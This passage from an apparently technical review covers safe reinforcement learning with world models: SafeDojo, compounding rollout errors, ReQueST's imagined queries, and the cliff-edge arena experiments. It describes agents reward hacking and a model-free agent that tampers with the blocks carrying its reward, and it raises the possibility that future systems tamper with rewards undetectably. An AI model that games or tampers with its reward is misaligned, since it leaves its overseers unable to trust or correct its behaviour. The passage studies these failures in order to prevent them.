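*Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) provides some evidence on the other side, showing a model that produced realistic failures after fine-tuning only on successful demonstrations. In its examples, the robot stops short of an object or drifts away after touching it. These failures differ only slightly from successful movements, so predicting them may require little information beyond what the demonstrations contain. The sample videos also don't show how often the model predicts a failure when the real robot would fail. A 2026 successor to the cliff-edge experiment by Rahtz and colleagues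 tests the question more directly by removing all unsafe recordings.

Most designers prefer to include failures. *WorldGuide* (2026) collects them from disturbances in a simulator, which produce a wide range of crude mistakes, such as knocking things over, and from partly trained policies, which produce near misses, such as letting go slightly too soon. Both sources give the model examples on either side of the boundary between success and failure.

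### SafeDojo's simulated collisions

*SafeDojo* (2026) applies training in imagination to a robot arm that must move objects without touching an obstacle. The policy is a vision-language-action model, which maps camera images and a written instruction to movements. The policy first learned from collision-free demonstrations.

The world model started as a general video generator with 14 billion parameters. For each suite of four tasks, it was trained further on 1,500 simulator recordings, 750 of which contained a collision. Given the current scene and the arm's next eight movements, the model predicts the next eight video frames. One network then rates each predicted frame for success. A separate, much smaller network estimates the chance of contact at each of the eight steps, using the current latent state and the proposed movements but not the predicted frames.

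Keeping these predictions separate lets the method distinguish an arm that completes the task by pushing the obstacle aside from one that avoids the obstacle but fails the task. The reward $r$ of a rollout is its average success rating. The cost $c$ is the average of the 16 highest contact probabilities. If a 240-step rollout has a 90 per cent chance of contact at 16 steps and no chance at the others, the average over all steps is 0.06, which looks harmless, while the average of the highest 16 is 0.9.

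The policy produces 16 rollouts from the same starting image. The method measures how far each one's reward and cost lie above or below the group's average, in standard deviations, and combines the two as

$$\hat A^{\text{safe}}=\hat A^{r}-\eta\,\hat A^{c}$$

If the result is positive, the policy becomes more likely to repeat that rollout's actions. For example, a rollout one standard deviation above average in reward and two above average in cost gets +0.6 when the weight $\eta$ is 0.2, so the policy moves towards it. When $\eta$ is 0.6, the same rollout gets −0.2 and the policy moves away from it. After each round, $\eta$ changes by 0.05 times the difference between the group's average cost and a limit of 0.2, so it rises while predicted collisions are too frequent. The limit serves as the budget of a constrained MDP.

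The simulated tests had two levels. At Level I, the obstacle stood near the object to be moved, as in training. At Level II, it stood farther away but in the arm's path. The table gives percentages of test episodes, and the contact rates are averages over the 16 tasks.

| Method | Level I: finished | Level I: finished without contact | Level I: any contact | Level II: finished without contact | Level II: any contact |
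|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 52.1 | 39.0 | 36.1 | 43.4 | 29.4 |
| AEGIS, a filter that blocks risky movements | 32.4 | 28.5 | 18.5 | 30.5 | 11.5 |
| SafeVLA, constrained learning without a world model | 54.3 | 45.0 | 28.8 | 49.5 | 24.1 |
| *SafeDojo* | 64.5 | 53.3 | 27.3 | 49.6 | 26.3 |

The main result is a gain of 8.25 percentage points over SafeVLA in tasks finished without contact at Level I. Most of that gain comes from finishing more tasks, since the two methods touched the obstacle almost equally often. At Level II, the lead shrinks to 0.12 points, which is one episode out of 800 if each task was run for 50 episodes, as the percentages suggest. The arm trained in imagination also touched the obstacle slightly more often than SafeVLA's did at that level.

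A policy can also meet the cost limit in imagined rollouts and still make the arm collide often. On one task, the final policy's average predicted cost was 0.10, well below the limit of 0.2, but the arm touched the obstacle in 28 per cent of test episodes.

The real-arm results are more impressive, though the sample is small. Over five tasks with ten trials each, the arm finished 38 of 50 trials with this method, 35 of them without touching a box in its way. SafeVLA finished 18 without contact, and the policy trained only on demonstrations finished five. Adapting the method to the real arm required 50 collision-free demonstrations per task but no real collisions.

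The simulator recorded when the arm touched the obstacle, and these records trained the contact predictor. The policy could then practise in the world model without adding to the 750 collisions per suite. By comparison, one of the SafeVLA policies went through 4,282 unsafe episodes in training. But the world model could learn about collisions only after engineers had built a simulator in which arms can hit things.

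### Errors that grow along a rollout

Even a model with suitable data makes small errors, and in a rollout each prediction starts from the one before. Suppose the model's predicted position is off by 1 cm after one step. At each later step, the existing error is multiplied by a factor $L$, and a new error of 1 cm is added. After $n$ steps, the error in centimetres is

$$1+L+L^2+\dots+L^{n-1}$$

At ten steps a second, this gives:

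| Factor $L$ | After 1 second | After 2.5 seconds | After 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 cm | 9 cm | 10 cm |
| 1.0 | 10 cm | 25 cm | 50 cm |
| 1.1 | 16 cm | 98 cm | 11.6 m |

The factor might be below 1 when the driver keeps steering back to the middle of the lane, so that old errors shrink. It might be above 1 in a slide, where a slightly wrong angle takes the car farther and farther from its predicted path. With a factor of 1.1 and the edge 3 metres away, the five-second prediction is useless for judging whether the car will fall, even though each step is accurate to a centimetre.

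Timor and colleagues calculate how much such errors can distort a policy's score. If $J$ is the score in the real environment and $\hat J$ the score in the model, then

$$|J-\hat J|\le\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma L_r(1+L_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)\left(1-\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi)\right)}\,\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$ are the largest errors in a single predicted reward and a single predicted state. $L_f$, $L_r$ and $L_\pi$ limit how sharply the next state, the reward and the policy's action can change in response to a small change in their inputs. The product $L_f(1+L_\pi)$ corresponds to the growth factor in the table. It includes $L_\pi$ because a policy given the wrong state also chooses a slightly wrong action. The bound applies only when $\gamma$ times this product is below 1.

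With $\gamma$ = 0.9, $L_r$ = 1 and $L_\pi$ = 0.25, the formula multiplies the reward error by 10. It multiplies the state error by 59 if the growth factor is 0.9, by about 113 if it is 1 and by 1,125 if it is 1.1. These multipliers describe the worst case. The bound held in all 525 numerical tests, but in the median test it was about 65 times larger than the actual difference.

The usual response is to keep rollouts short, which conflicts with the need to foresee danger. In the method of Thomas and colleagues, a rollout should be longer than $H^*$, or it may end before the doomed car leaves the road. *WoVR* (2026) eases the conflict by starting some rollouts at critical moments, especially ones where the current policy has failed. The model can then predict the last second before the hairpin without first predicting the whole drive up to it.

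### Policies that exploit the model's mistakes

Training in imagination, like training in an engineered simulator, searches for the highest score and so tends to find the model's mistakes. Suppose the model correctly predicts 999 of 1,000 possible lines through the hairpin, and the best of those earns 8 points. It wrongly predicts that the last line, which cuts across the drop, is on solid ground and earns 12 points. The search will pick that line. A sequence of plausible predictions can lead up to such an error.

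*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it ranks one policy strictly above another when the real environment ranks them the other way round. The paper proves that exploitability is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large. It also derives a "safe horizon", a rollout length within which an agent can avoid exploitation in a weaker sense.

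A method with an uncertainty penalty predicts each rollout with every model in an ensemble and subtracts points where the predictions differ. Suppose five models place the car within 10 cm of each other on the ordinary line, but their predictions for the line across the drop are spread over 3 metres. At 2 points per metre of spread, the ordinary line scores 8 − 0.2 = 7.8 and the other scores 12 − 6 = 6, so the policy stays on the road. *HaWMPO* (2026) instead trains a separate model to estimate how reliable each imagined rollout is, and uses this estimate when it updates the policy.

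Such a penalty has the same weakness as Conservative Q-learning, since it also discourages crossing a safe but unfamiliar bridge. A more serious weakness is that the models can agree and all be wrong.

### When the whole ensemble is wrong

Cao and Bansal (2026) demonstrate this with a simulated car in *When World Models Lie*. They trained a world model on 1,500 drives around obstacles, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as before. The ensemble's disagreement hardly changed when the car entered the zone. All its members had learned the old speed, so they confidently predicted the same wrong position, and a safety system that relied on their disagreement let the car crash.

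Cao and Bansal's method, like competing systems, is a filter. An ordinary policy does the task, and a safety policy takes over when danger is near. The filter judges danger using a value $V$, learned from imagined rollouts, which estimates the smallest safety margin the robot will have from now on if it behaves as safely as possible. If the world model is too optimistic, $V$ will be too, and the remedy is to compare predictions with real outcomes.

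At each step, the filter measures the distance between the latent state the model predicted and the one it infers from the new camera image. It uses the distances recorded so far to set a radius around the next predicted state, then uses the lowest $V$ it can find within that radius. Suppose $V$ is 0.3 at the predicted state and can fall by 0.1 per unit of distance, and the safety policy takes over at 0.15. With a radius of 1, the lowest value is 0.2 and the ordinary policy continues, but with a radius of 2, it is 0.1 and the safety policy takes over.

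The radius is a percentile of the recorded errors, initially the 80th. If an error exceeds the radius, the filter raises the percentile by 4 points, and otherwise lowers it by 1 point. A fixed maximum stops the radius from growing so large that everything looks dangerous. In the slippery zone, the prediction error jumped, the radius widened, and the safety policy steered the car away in time.

Cao and Bansal also tested the filter on a simulated arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The world model's data consisted of 3,000 scripted attempts, of which 1,286 failed and 1,714 were safe. Under ordinary conditions, the filter had the lowest failure rate of the methods tested and a comparable success rate. When they delayed the camera images or changed the model's time step, the filter had the highest success rate. The filter based on ensemble disagreement failed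 less often in those conditions, but it often stopped the arm from finishing the task.

In a test with a real robot arm that tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, the model learned from 350 successful and 150 failed attempts. The experimenters replayed recorded movements that had ended in failure to see how many of those failures each filter could prevent. When the camera images were delayed, their filter prevented twice as many as the best competing filter.

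The method's guarantee limits how often prediction errors exceed the radius, not how often accidents happen. With the settings for the simulated arm, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that the error exceeds the radius in at most a fraction $0.3+17/T$ of $T$ steps, which is 47 per cent for 100 steps. The guarantee assumes that the new run resembles the ones used to set the maximum radius, which may be false when, for example, a road has just frozen.

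The filter can respond to a wrong prediction only after it has failed. On the icy hairpin, the car has to slide a little before the radius widens, and it needs enough road left to recover. The correction comes too late if the first sign of the model's error is the fall.

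## Asking people to judge imagined behaviour: the ReQueST method

A world model can predict a fall without labelling it as bad, so that judgement has to come from another source. Thomas and colleagues relied on an engineer who could list the violations, and SafeDojo used a simulator that recorded every contact with an obstacle. Neither method would identify an embarrassing email, because that takes a person.

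ReQueST, short for reward query synthesis via trajectory optimisation, asks a person to judge imagined behaviour before the agent acts. Leike and Reddy outlined the method in 2019. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2020) present it in full in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, where they describe it as asking the user "what if?" questions. Earlier methods of learning from human feedback showed people what the agent had already done. Leike and Reddy point out that the agent therefore had to visit an unsafe state before anyone could say it was unsafe.

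### From recorded drives to a reward model

The user knows what is good and what is unsafe, but the user's time is expensive. On the mountain road, the method works like this:

1. Collect recorded drives and train two models on them. One generates plausible starting states, such as the car 30 metres before the hairpin. The other is the world model. Together they form a generative model of trajectories, meaning whole stretches of driving.
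2. Synthesise a query, which is an imagined stretch of driving that should be informative.
3. Have the user label each transition in it (a state, an action and the next state) as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. Retrain an ensemble of reward models on all the labels so far.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the user is satisfied with the reward models.
6. Put the car on the road with model predictive control, using the reward models to score the world model's predictions.

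The car doesn't move between steps 1 and 6. Its accidents during that time are all imaginary.

A planner needs numbers, so the designers assign a reward to each label, for example +1 for good, 0 for neutral and −10 for unsafe. Early on, one of the networks might give a picture of the car's front wheels hanging over the edge a 20 per cent chance of being good, 70 per cent of being neutral and 10 per cent of being unsafe. Its predicted reward is then 0.2 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 + 0.1 × (−10) = −0.8. After the user has labelled a few similar pictures as unsafe, the chances might be 1, 1 and 98 per cent, which gives a predicted reward of −9.79.

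Errors in the world model affect both the scenes it generates for the user to judge and its later predictions of what the real car's actions will do.

### Informative but possible

Random imagined drives would make poor queries. Most would show the car somewhere on the road doing nothing remarkable, and the user would spend an afternoon labelling them neutral. ReQueST instead searches for the trajectory $\tau$ that maximises

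$$J(\tau)+\lambda \log p(\tau)$$

The first term, $J(\tau)$, measures how much the reward models could learn from the user's answer. Calculating this exactly would require working out how much each possible answer would improve the final agent. That takes far too much computation, so Reddy and colleagues use simpler proxies.

The second term measures how realistic the trajectory is. Leaving aside how probable the actions are, it is

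$$\log p(\tau)=\log p(s_0)+\sum_{t}\log p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

where $s_0$ is the starting state and $p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$ is the probability, according to the world model, that action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ leads to $s_{t+1}$. One nearly impossible step, such as a jump from the road to the bottom of the ravine in a tenth of a second, makes the whole sum very low.

The search starts from some trajectory and changes it in small steps, each time in the direction that raises the objective. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much realism counts. Here are three candidate queries with invented scores:

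| Imagined drive | $J$ | $\log p$ | Total, $\lambda$ = 0 | Total, $\lambda$ = 0.1 | Total, $\lambda$ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down the middle of the lane | 0.1 | −2 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −1.9 |
| A slide towards the edge at the hairpin | 2 | −8 | 2 | 1.2 | −6 |
| The car flickers between the road and mid-air | 5 | −60 | 5 | −1 | −55 |

With $\lambda$ at 0, the search picks the flickering car, which gives the reward models a lot of information about something that never happens. With $\lambda$ at 1, it picks the ordinary drive, which gives them almost no new information. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, it picks the slide, which is rare but could really happen to the car, so the user's label would be useful.

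Unrealistic queries can still be useful. A label on an unrealistic scene can correct a reward model's errors about what makes a scene dangerous, and some scenes that seem unrealistic turn out to be possible.

### Four ways of looking for mistakes

ReQueST uses four versions of $J$, because a reward model can be wrong in ways that no single search would find. In the following example, three networks predict the reward for four imagined situations near the drop:

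| Imagined situation | Predictions | User's label | Which search finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wheel on loose gravel beside the drop | 1, 0, −9 | Unsafe | Greatest uncertainty |
| Straight over the edge towards the road below | 1, 1, 1 | Unsafe | Highest predicted reward |
| Across a narrow but sound bridge | −9, −9, −9 | Good | Lowest predicted reward |
| Stopped on a railway crossing | 0, 0, 0 | Unsafe | Greatest novelty |

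The search for uncertainty looks for trajectories on which the networks disagree. On the gravel, at least one of them must be badly wrong, and the user's label shows which. But in the other rows all three networks give the same wrong answer, so this search would not select those cases. Ensembles of world models have the same weakness, as the car in Cao and Bansal's slippery zone showed.

Searching for high predicted reward finds behaviour that the networks wrongly rate highly. For example, they may have learned to reward getting closer to the pass, even if the quickest way there leads over the edge. Searching for low predicted reward mainly supplies examples of danger. It sends the imagined car to the places the networks rate worst, so that the user can confirm which are really unsafe. It also exposes false alarms, because the user can say when a place is safe. Conservative Q-learning avoided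 the safe bridge as long as nobody had driven across it, but here a person can look at the bridge and approve it.

The fourth search looks for trajectories unlike any the user has already labelled, regardless of the networks' predictions. Of the four, only this search has an objective that would lead it to the railway crossing, where the networks' predictions agree and the predicted reward is neither high nor low.

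Leike and Reddy show what the four searches produced in Car Racing, a video game seen from above in which a car has to stay on a winding road surrounded by grass. With a fully trained reward model, the search for uncertainty made the imagined car drive to the edge of the road and slow down. The search for high reward took it along the road and round a bend, and the search for low reward took it onto the grass as fast as possible. The search for novelty kept it still, which is useful to ask about because if a network has been trained only on moving cars, its training data doesn't show whether stopping in the road is acceptable.

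In a further experiment, Reddy and colleagues left out some of the four searches to see how much each contributed. Each search's usefulness depended on the task and on how many labels the reward models already had.

### Catching reward hacking before the agent acts

An agent is reward hacking when it collects a high reward without doing what its designers wanted, as the simulated cars in Tartu did when they dodged the penalty for running a red light. ReQueST deliberately searches for such behaviour in imagined situations, while the reward model is still easy to correct.

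The search for high predicted reward suits this purpose because the finished agent will also use model predictive control to look for actions with the highest predicted reward. If the reward models wrongly predict a high reward for the plunge to the road below, the query shows the user that plunge before the first real drive, when the planner might otherwise choose it.

In an example from Reddy and colleagues, an agent moves around a square, starting in the lower left corner. The goal lies up and to the right, so a reward model trained only on trips to the goal may predict that moving up and to the right is good everywhere. An agent that followed this model would overshoot the goal and keep going. When the search for imagined behaviour with high predicted reward produces this overshoot, the user can label the moves past the goal as not good. After retraining, the search has to find something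 else, and eventually the imagined behaviour with the highest predicted reward should be behaviour the user wants.

This doesn't prove that no loophole is left, because the user sees some of the mistakes with the highest predicted reward, but not necessarily all of them. A search that proceeds by small steps can stop at a fairly good trajectory and miss a better one far away. On the real road, the planner will also start from situations that no query included.

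### Digits, a trap and a racing car

Reddy and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. They compared it with methods adapted from earlier work, in which the user judged only behaviour in the training environment. One of these used random behaviour, and another used the behaviour of an agent that tried to maximise the reward it had learned so far. The test environment had different starting states from the training environment.

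In the first task, the agent identifies a handwritten digit from a picture. The episode ends after one action, so the task tests how well the method chooses its questions but doesn't test planning. The training environment lacked some digits that appeared in the test, but ReQueST's generative model had learned from pictures of all ten. Its questions could therefore cover digits that were missing from its competitors' training.

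The second task took place on a square with a circular goal near the lower left corner and a circular trap near the upper right. The agent started at the lower left corner, (0, 0), in training and at the upper right corner, (1, 1), in the test, where it had to get round the trap to reach the goal. A competing method, which draws its questions from the agent's behaviour in the training environment, never produces any about the trap, because the agent finds the goal almost immediately and has no reason to go further. ReQueST could generate questions about any point on the square, including points inside the trap.

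ReQueST's reward model learned to classify all the unsafe states correctly, and its agent never entered the trap. The competing agents entered it about 75 per cent of the time. According to the curves that Leike and Reddy published, ReQueST's agent reached the goal in roughly 60 to 80 per cent of test runs, while the competing agents never reached it. The curves also show that after only a few queries, ReQueST's agent crashed about 90 per cent of the time, much like the others. The method leaves it to the user to decide when the reward model is good enough, so an impatient user could stop asking too early and release an agent that is still dangerous.

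The set-up favours ReQueST by design, because the trap matters only from a starting point that the competing methods don't have access to during training. When Reddy and colleagues tested the agents in the environment where they had trained, ReQueST had no advantage. The comparison is still relevant to safety, since a car that has only ever started in the valley may have to start at the pass. But it doesn't show that imagined questions are better when the questions and the test cover the same situations.

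The navigation task also provides little evidence about learned world models, because the researchers wrote its rules of movement by hand. Each query was a single move. They set $\lambda$ to 0, which is unlikely to do harm on this square, because any point is a possible position and the equations give the exact result of every move. So the experiment shows that a method can learn about a trap without visiting it, given correct physics and someone who knows where the trap is.

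Car Racing is a stronger test because the agent sees only images and has to learn how they change. Its world model predicted latent states rather than full images. The agent had to visit as many patches of road as possible and keep off the grass. With enough queries, ReQueST's agent earned a reward of nearly 1,700, while the competing agents stayed below 1,000. But grass is a mild danger. A car that runs onto it can usually drive back, and recordings that include a few such mistakes are easy to get.

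Reddy and colleagues also varied $\lambda$ to see how realistic the queries needed to be. They found that no single balance between realistic and informative queries was best for every task, plausibly because an unusual position in a plain square is still valid, while an unusual latent state may decode to an unrecognisable image. Anyone using the method on a new machine would therefore need to tune $\lambda$ too, ideally without running the machine in the real world.

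### A simulated user and an unsafe first step

All the labels in these experiments came from a "synthetic oracle", a program that stood in for the user, according to the code page for *ReQueST*. Unlike a person, the program doesn't get tired, change its mind or overlook a wheel on the gravel. It can also label blurred or impossible scenes that would leave a person guessing, so the best value of $\lambda$ for a real user may well be higher than the experiments suggest. Rahtz and colleagues later replaced the program with people in experiments set in a 3D arena.

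Real users also have to wait while ReQueST synthesises queries. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) ran ReQueST in Car Racing with a person, and their computer needed more than three minutes to synthesise each 50-step query. The best model used 75 queries, which took about four hours of waiting and another 100 minutes or so of labelling.

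A more basic problem is collecting the data for the world model safely. The agent learns about rewards without acting, but somebody has to act to show how the environment responds. In the 2020 experiments, this data came from random exploration. On a mountain, random exploration could cause the same accident earlier, during data collection.

Reddy and colleagues reply that many later tasks can make use of the same random driving. The car responds to its brakes in the same way whether it is delivering post or taking children to school, so a team can train the world model once and then learn a separate reward model for each job. If the random driving led to 200 falls and the model served 50 jobs, that would be four falls per job. An online learner might need 200 falls for each job. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (Liu, Datta and colleagues,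 2023) makes the same argument for one robot that serves many users with different preferences.

Spreading the 200 falls over 50 jobs doesn't prevent them, and at least the first happens before any of the jobs has begun. The argument is persuasive if the falls do little harm, for instance because the car is empty and the slope is a low bank of foam, but it is much weaker if a fall would be a catastrophe. The alternative, which Leike and Reddy also suggest, is to use recordings of safe driving. This requires no falls, but the world model may not learn to simulate one, and the user can't condemn a scene that the model never generates.

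The person's answers can also mislead if the imagined physics is wrong. Suppose the world model lets the car drive through a rock and arrive early. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, warn that someone judging only how well the task went may approve of this shortcut and so reinforce the model's mistake. They propose asking which of two imagined trajectories looks more physically realistic, and using the answers to correct the world model itself.

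### Asking for less from the user

Labelling every transition is laborious. A five-second query at ten steps a second needs 50 labels, and most of them say the same thing as the label before. Liu and colleagues object to this burden and have the user compare two imagined trajectories instead. Their reward model assumes that the user prefers trajectory $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$ with probability

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2)=\frac{e^{R(\tau_1)}}{e^{R(\tau_1)}+e^{R(\tau_2)}}$$

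where $R$ is a trajectory's total reward. If the totals are 2 and 0, the user should pick the first about 88 per cent of the time. Training adjusts the predicted rewards until they fit the choices the user really made.

One comparison replaces 50 labels but contains less information. If the car goes over the edge in both trajectories, the user can say which fall is worse but not that both are unacceptable. And comparing a good drive with one that ends in a fall doesn't identify when the second drive went wrong.

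The method gets its trajectories by reusing action sequences that the planner has already tried in the world model, so it needs no separate search. However, it plans with the reward model while the user is still teaching that model, and it carries out the chosen actions in the real environment. Liu and colleagues report that this takes fewer real steps than methods without a world model. But it loses the advantage ReQueST has near a cliff, where the agent stays off the road until the user is satisfied.

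Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, keep the whole process offline. They learn the world model from fixed recordings, ask for comparisons between simulated rollouts, and choose a policy cautiously wherever the recordings are thin. They also work out how far the result can fall short of the best policy. For a simpler version that asks about recorded drives, the limit has roughly the form

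$$\frac{A}{\sqrt{N_o}}+\frac{B}{\sqrt{N_p}}$$

if one ignores logarithms. $N_o$ is the number of recorded steps and $N_p$ the number of comparisons. $A$ is larger when the recordings cover the best policy's route poorly, and $B$ depends on how well the comparisons cover what matters for the reward.

Suppose that with a million recorded steps and 100 comparisons, each term comes to 10 points. Asking for 10,000 comparisons instead would cut the second term to 1 point, but the total would still be 11. Only better recordings can reduce the first term, because the user's answers are about what is good, not how the car moves. The guarantee for simulated rollouts likewise depends on how well the recordings cover the best policy.

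Pace and colleagues also choose their questions differently from ReQueST. They find it more efficient to focus on policies that might still be the best than to learn the reward everywhere. This takes fewer questions if the car will be used where the designers expect. ReQueST includes some questions about places a good driver would never go, and in the navigation task those were the questions that mattered when the starting point moved.

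## The cliff-edge experiment with human contractors and its 2026 successor

In the first ReQueST experiments, DeepMind (2019) tested the method with simulated users on a flat square and in a racing game. Rahtz and colleagues then tested the cliff example itself by putting an agent in a 3D arena with an open edge, and had people supply all the recordings and judgements.

### Apples on a platform without walls

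The agent sees the arena through small first-person colour images, and can move forwards or backwards and turn. Two apples lie in the open. A third is behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. The agent eats an apple by getting close to it. An episode ends when the agent eats the third apple or after 900 steps, which is about 15 seconds. With the walls removed, the agent can also walk off the side, which ends the episode. The arena comes in three sizes. The distance from the agent's starting point to each apple is the same in all three, so a larger arena leaves more room for error.

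The arena is simulated, so a fall hurts nobody. But it stands in for the real world in the experiment, in that the agent can't look up its rules and every fall counts.

Twenty contractors spent eight hours each steering through the arena with a keyboard. Their 160 person-hours produced 15,000 recordings with about 10 million frames. Their instructions were to explore, not to collect as many apples as possible. This meant visiting the middle and the edges, looking at everything from many angles, sometimes walking backwards, and never falling off. The agent can move at any speed, but a key is either up or down, so the program varied the strength of each key press at random, which made the controls jerky.

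The team trained a world model on these recordings for about two weeks on eight GPUs. Training compared predicted images with recorded ones many steps ahead, because a model that predicts only the next frame well soon produces nonsense in a long rollout.

### Drawing a reward with the mouse

A contractor then watched imagined clips of 50 steps and drew a curve for each, called a reward sketch. The curve's height, from −1 to 1, showed how well the agent was doing at each moment. With no apple in view, the height was 0. It rose as the agent approached an apple and reached 1 when the agent was very close. If the agent got too close to the edge or fell off, the curve had to drop straight to −1, even with an apple nearby. Under the instructions, the contractor could not use any height between −1 and 0.

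There were two rounds of feedback. The first used 500 clips of random actions, and the sketches trained a first reward model. For the second, a search produced 100 clips with the highest reward that this model would predict and 100 with the lowest, and the new sketches corrected it. Rahtz and colleagues put the total at 10 person-hours. (They also say that a sketch took about 90 seconds, which would make 17.5 hours for 700 sketches. Either way, it is far less than the 160 hours of recordings.)

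Sketches contain much more information than the three labels of the original method. When the team tried those labels instead, the agent barely managed to eat one apple. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed the agent eating an apple, so the reward model had about 10 examples of "good". A sketch also scores the agent for walking towards an apple it never reaches.

But an agent that earns reward for being near an apple does best to stand next to it forever. The team therefore hand-coded a bonus of 100 points, given whenever the predicted reward reached 0.7 and then fell to 0.1 or less within 15 steps. The predicted reward falls this way when the agent eats an apple and the apple disappears, but also when the agent walks up to an apple and turns sharply away. The agent sometimes turned away like this, then looked back at the apple and did it again.

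The finished agent uses model predictive control. It generates 128 random action sequences of 100 steps, each of which turns one way for a while and then goes forward. The world model predicts the images, the reward model scores them, and the agent carries out the first 50 steps of the best sequence before planning again. An episode of 900 steps therefore takes 18 rounds of planning and 18 × 128 × 100 = 230,400 imagined steps. On 50 machines, planning and acting out 15 seconds of play took about 15 minutes. The agent also follows each plan for nearly a second before replanning. A car at 50 km/h covers about 12 metres in that time, which is too far to drive without replanning at a hairpin.

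Another risk is that the bonus for an apple at the very edge could outweigh the contractors' −1 per step, although their instructions said that staying away from the edge mattered more than apples. The planner discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, so a plan that spent all 100 steps at the edge would lose about 63 points, while a bonus within the first 30 steps is worth at least 74. In the larger arenas, the apples lie well away from the edge, so collecting them rarely conflicts with avoiding it.

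### Who fell, and how often

For comparison, the team trained a model-free agent called R2D2, which received the true rewards of +1 for each apple and −1 for each fall. It learned to eat all three apples, but it fell more than 900 times in training even in the best case. Larger penalties of −5 and −10 stopped it from learning the task rather than making it more careful.

| Agent | Apples eaten, out of 3 | Falls |
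|---|---|---|
| Random movements | 1 | In about half of 100 test episodes |
| Model-free | 3 | More than 900 in training |
| ReQueST with sketches | 2 | Between a third and a twentieth as many in training, all by contractors |

After training, the ReQueST agent made what Rahtz and colleagues describe as very few errors. The agent didn't move during training, so all the falls in that phase happened to contractors while they were recording. If the model-free agent fell at least 900 times, and the contractors at most 20 times less often, the contractors fell at least 45 times in each size of arena. The team hadn't tried very hard to prevent falls, and expects that paying people to be more careful would bring the number close to zero. That seems plausible for walking around a platform, but on a real cliff the first fall would have ended the experiment.

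The count also leaves something out. The reward model's error on held-out sketches turned out to be a poor guide to how well the agent would do. The team therefore chose the model's settings by running agents in the arena itself, which they acknowledge wouldn't be possible on a real machine. Any falls during those trials don't appear in the training total. (The trials that set up the model-free agent aren't in its 900 either.)

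The team's world models weren't good enough to replace the trials. In principle, a user could let the finished agent play whole imaginary episodes and watch for falls, but apples flickered in and out of existence, and long rollouts sometimes turned into a jumble of colours. Users therefore can't yet rely on these episodes to decide whether the agent is ready for the real arena.

Rahtz and colleagues trained world models on different numbers of recordings of random actions, up to 100,000. The prediction error fell smoothly as the data grew, but the benefit levelled off at around 100,000. Even the model trained on that many recordings produced blurred apples, so they suspect its design caused the blur. The agent's performance stopped improving after roughly 250 sketches.

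### Removing every recorded fall

The contractors sometimes fell, so the world model could have learned about falling from their recordings. Rahtz and colleagues therefore removed every recording that contained an unsafe state, trained a new world model, had contractors sketch new clips from it, and trained new reward models. The resulting agent was about as safe in tests as the original one.

An agent can learn to avoid an edge that nobody has fallen off, probably because the contractors, as instructed, gave −1 for being too close to the edge as well as for falling. The safe recordings still showed the edge from close up, because people had gone there on purpose. The world model only had to predict what the edge looks like from nearby, and a person who already knew about edges labelled being that close as bad.

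The agent only needed to recognise a strip of floor along the edge and keep off it, so the test doesn't show that a world model can predict a fall it has never seen. A walking agent can stay safe this way, but a car that enters a hairpin at 65 km/h may already be unable to avoid a crash while it is still in the middle of the road, where nothing looks wrong. The reward model in this experiment wouldn't detect that danger, because it judged one image at a time and a single image doesn't show speed.

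### Blocks that carry the reward

A second version of the arena replaces the cliff with a subtler danger. An agent's reward has to reach it through some physical mechanism, which a capable agent might interfere with. Here, the distance between two red blocks determines the reward in training. The reward is 0 when the blocks are 1 metre apart and rises by one point for each further metre. Touching a block counts as unsafe.

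If the agent moves one of the blocks, the program puts it back at the next step. If it moves the other, the distance stays wrong until the end of the episode. If the agent pushes that block until the two are 5 metres apart with 800 steps to go, it receives 4 points per step, or 3,200 in total, while all three apples together are worth 3. The model-free agent learned to push the blocks as far apart as possible and hardly performed the task. Its reward was stuck at a high level, so it could no longer detect what it earned for apples. A penalty for touching the blocks wouldn't obviously have helped, because it would have had to be delivered through the same blocks.

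The ReQueST agent had no such incentive, because its reward model came from sketches of imagined clips. It was the only agent that could do the task. But it touched the blocks more often than the ReQueST agent in the earlier experiment fell off the cliff, especially in the smaller arenas, where the blocks are hard to avoid. As before, removing all recordings of people touching the blocks made no significant difference to its safety.

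### Plastic cups and porcelain cups

The method needs people who can explore without having accidents. Twenty contractors could share the work here because anyone can walk around a platform. Few people can fly a helicopter, and Rahtz and colleagues point out that careful exploration wouldn't be enough for aerobatics. An expert would have to fly the manoeuvres to show how the helicopter behaves in them. The contractors were also told to approach the drop from as many angles as possible, which a bus driver couldn't reasonably be asked to do.

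Some accidents happen so suddenly that there is almost no intermediate state for a person to mark as too close to danger. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where the cup is safe until it starts to fall. The team could record plastic cups being dropped and hope that the world model generalizes to porcelain. Or the agent might stay so close to good behaviour, carrying the cup with its grippers closed, that it never needs the warning. That won't always work either, because some dangers are hard to avoid without knowing about them, like the red blocks that stood on the way to the apples.

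People also have to recognise danger. Rahtz and colleagues consider this a reasonable assumption for present tasks but not necessarily for future systems, which might tamper with their rewards in ways that nobody can spot. Blurred video is a more ordinary problem, because the instructions told contractors to draw a 0 when a clip was too blurred to follow. A world model is likely to blur the scenes for which it has the least data, including falls if none have been recorded, so a contractor might score a fall as neutral. In the arena, the −1 for approaching the edge made up for this, but there would be no such penalty leading up to a dropped cup.

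### Driving inside the world model

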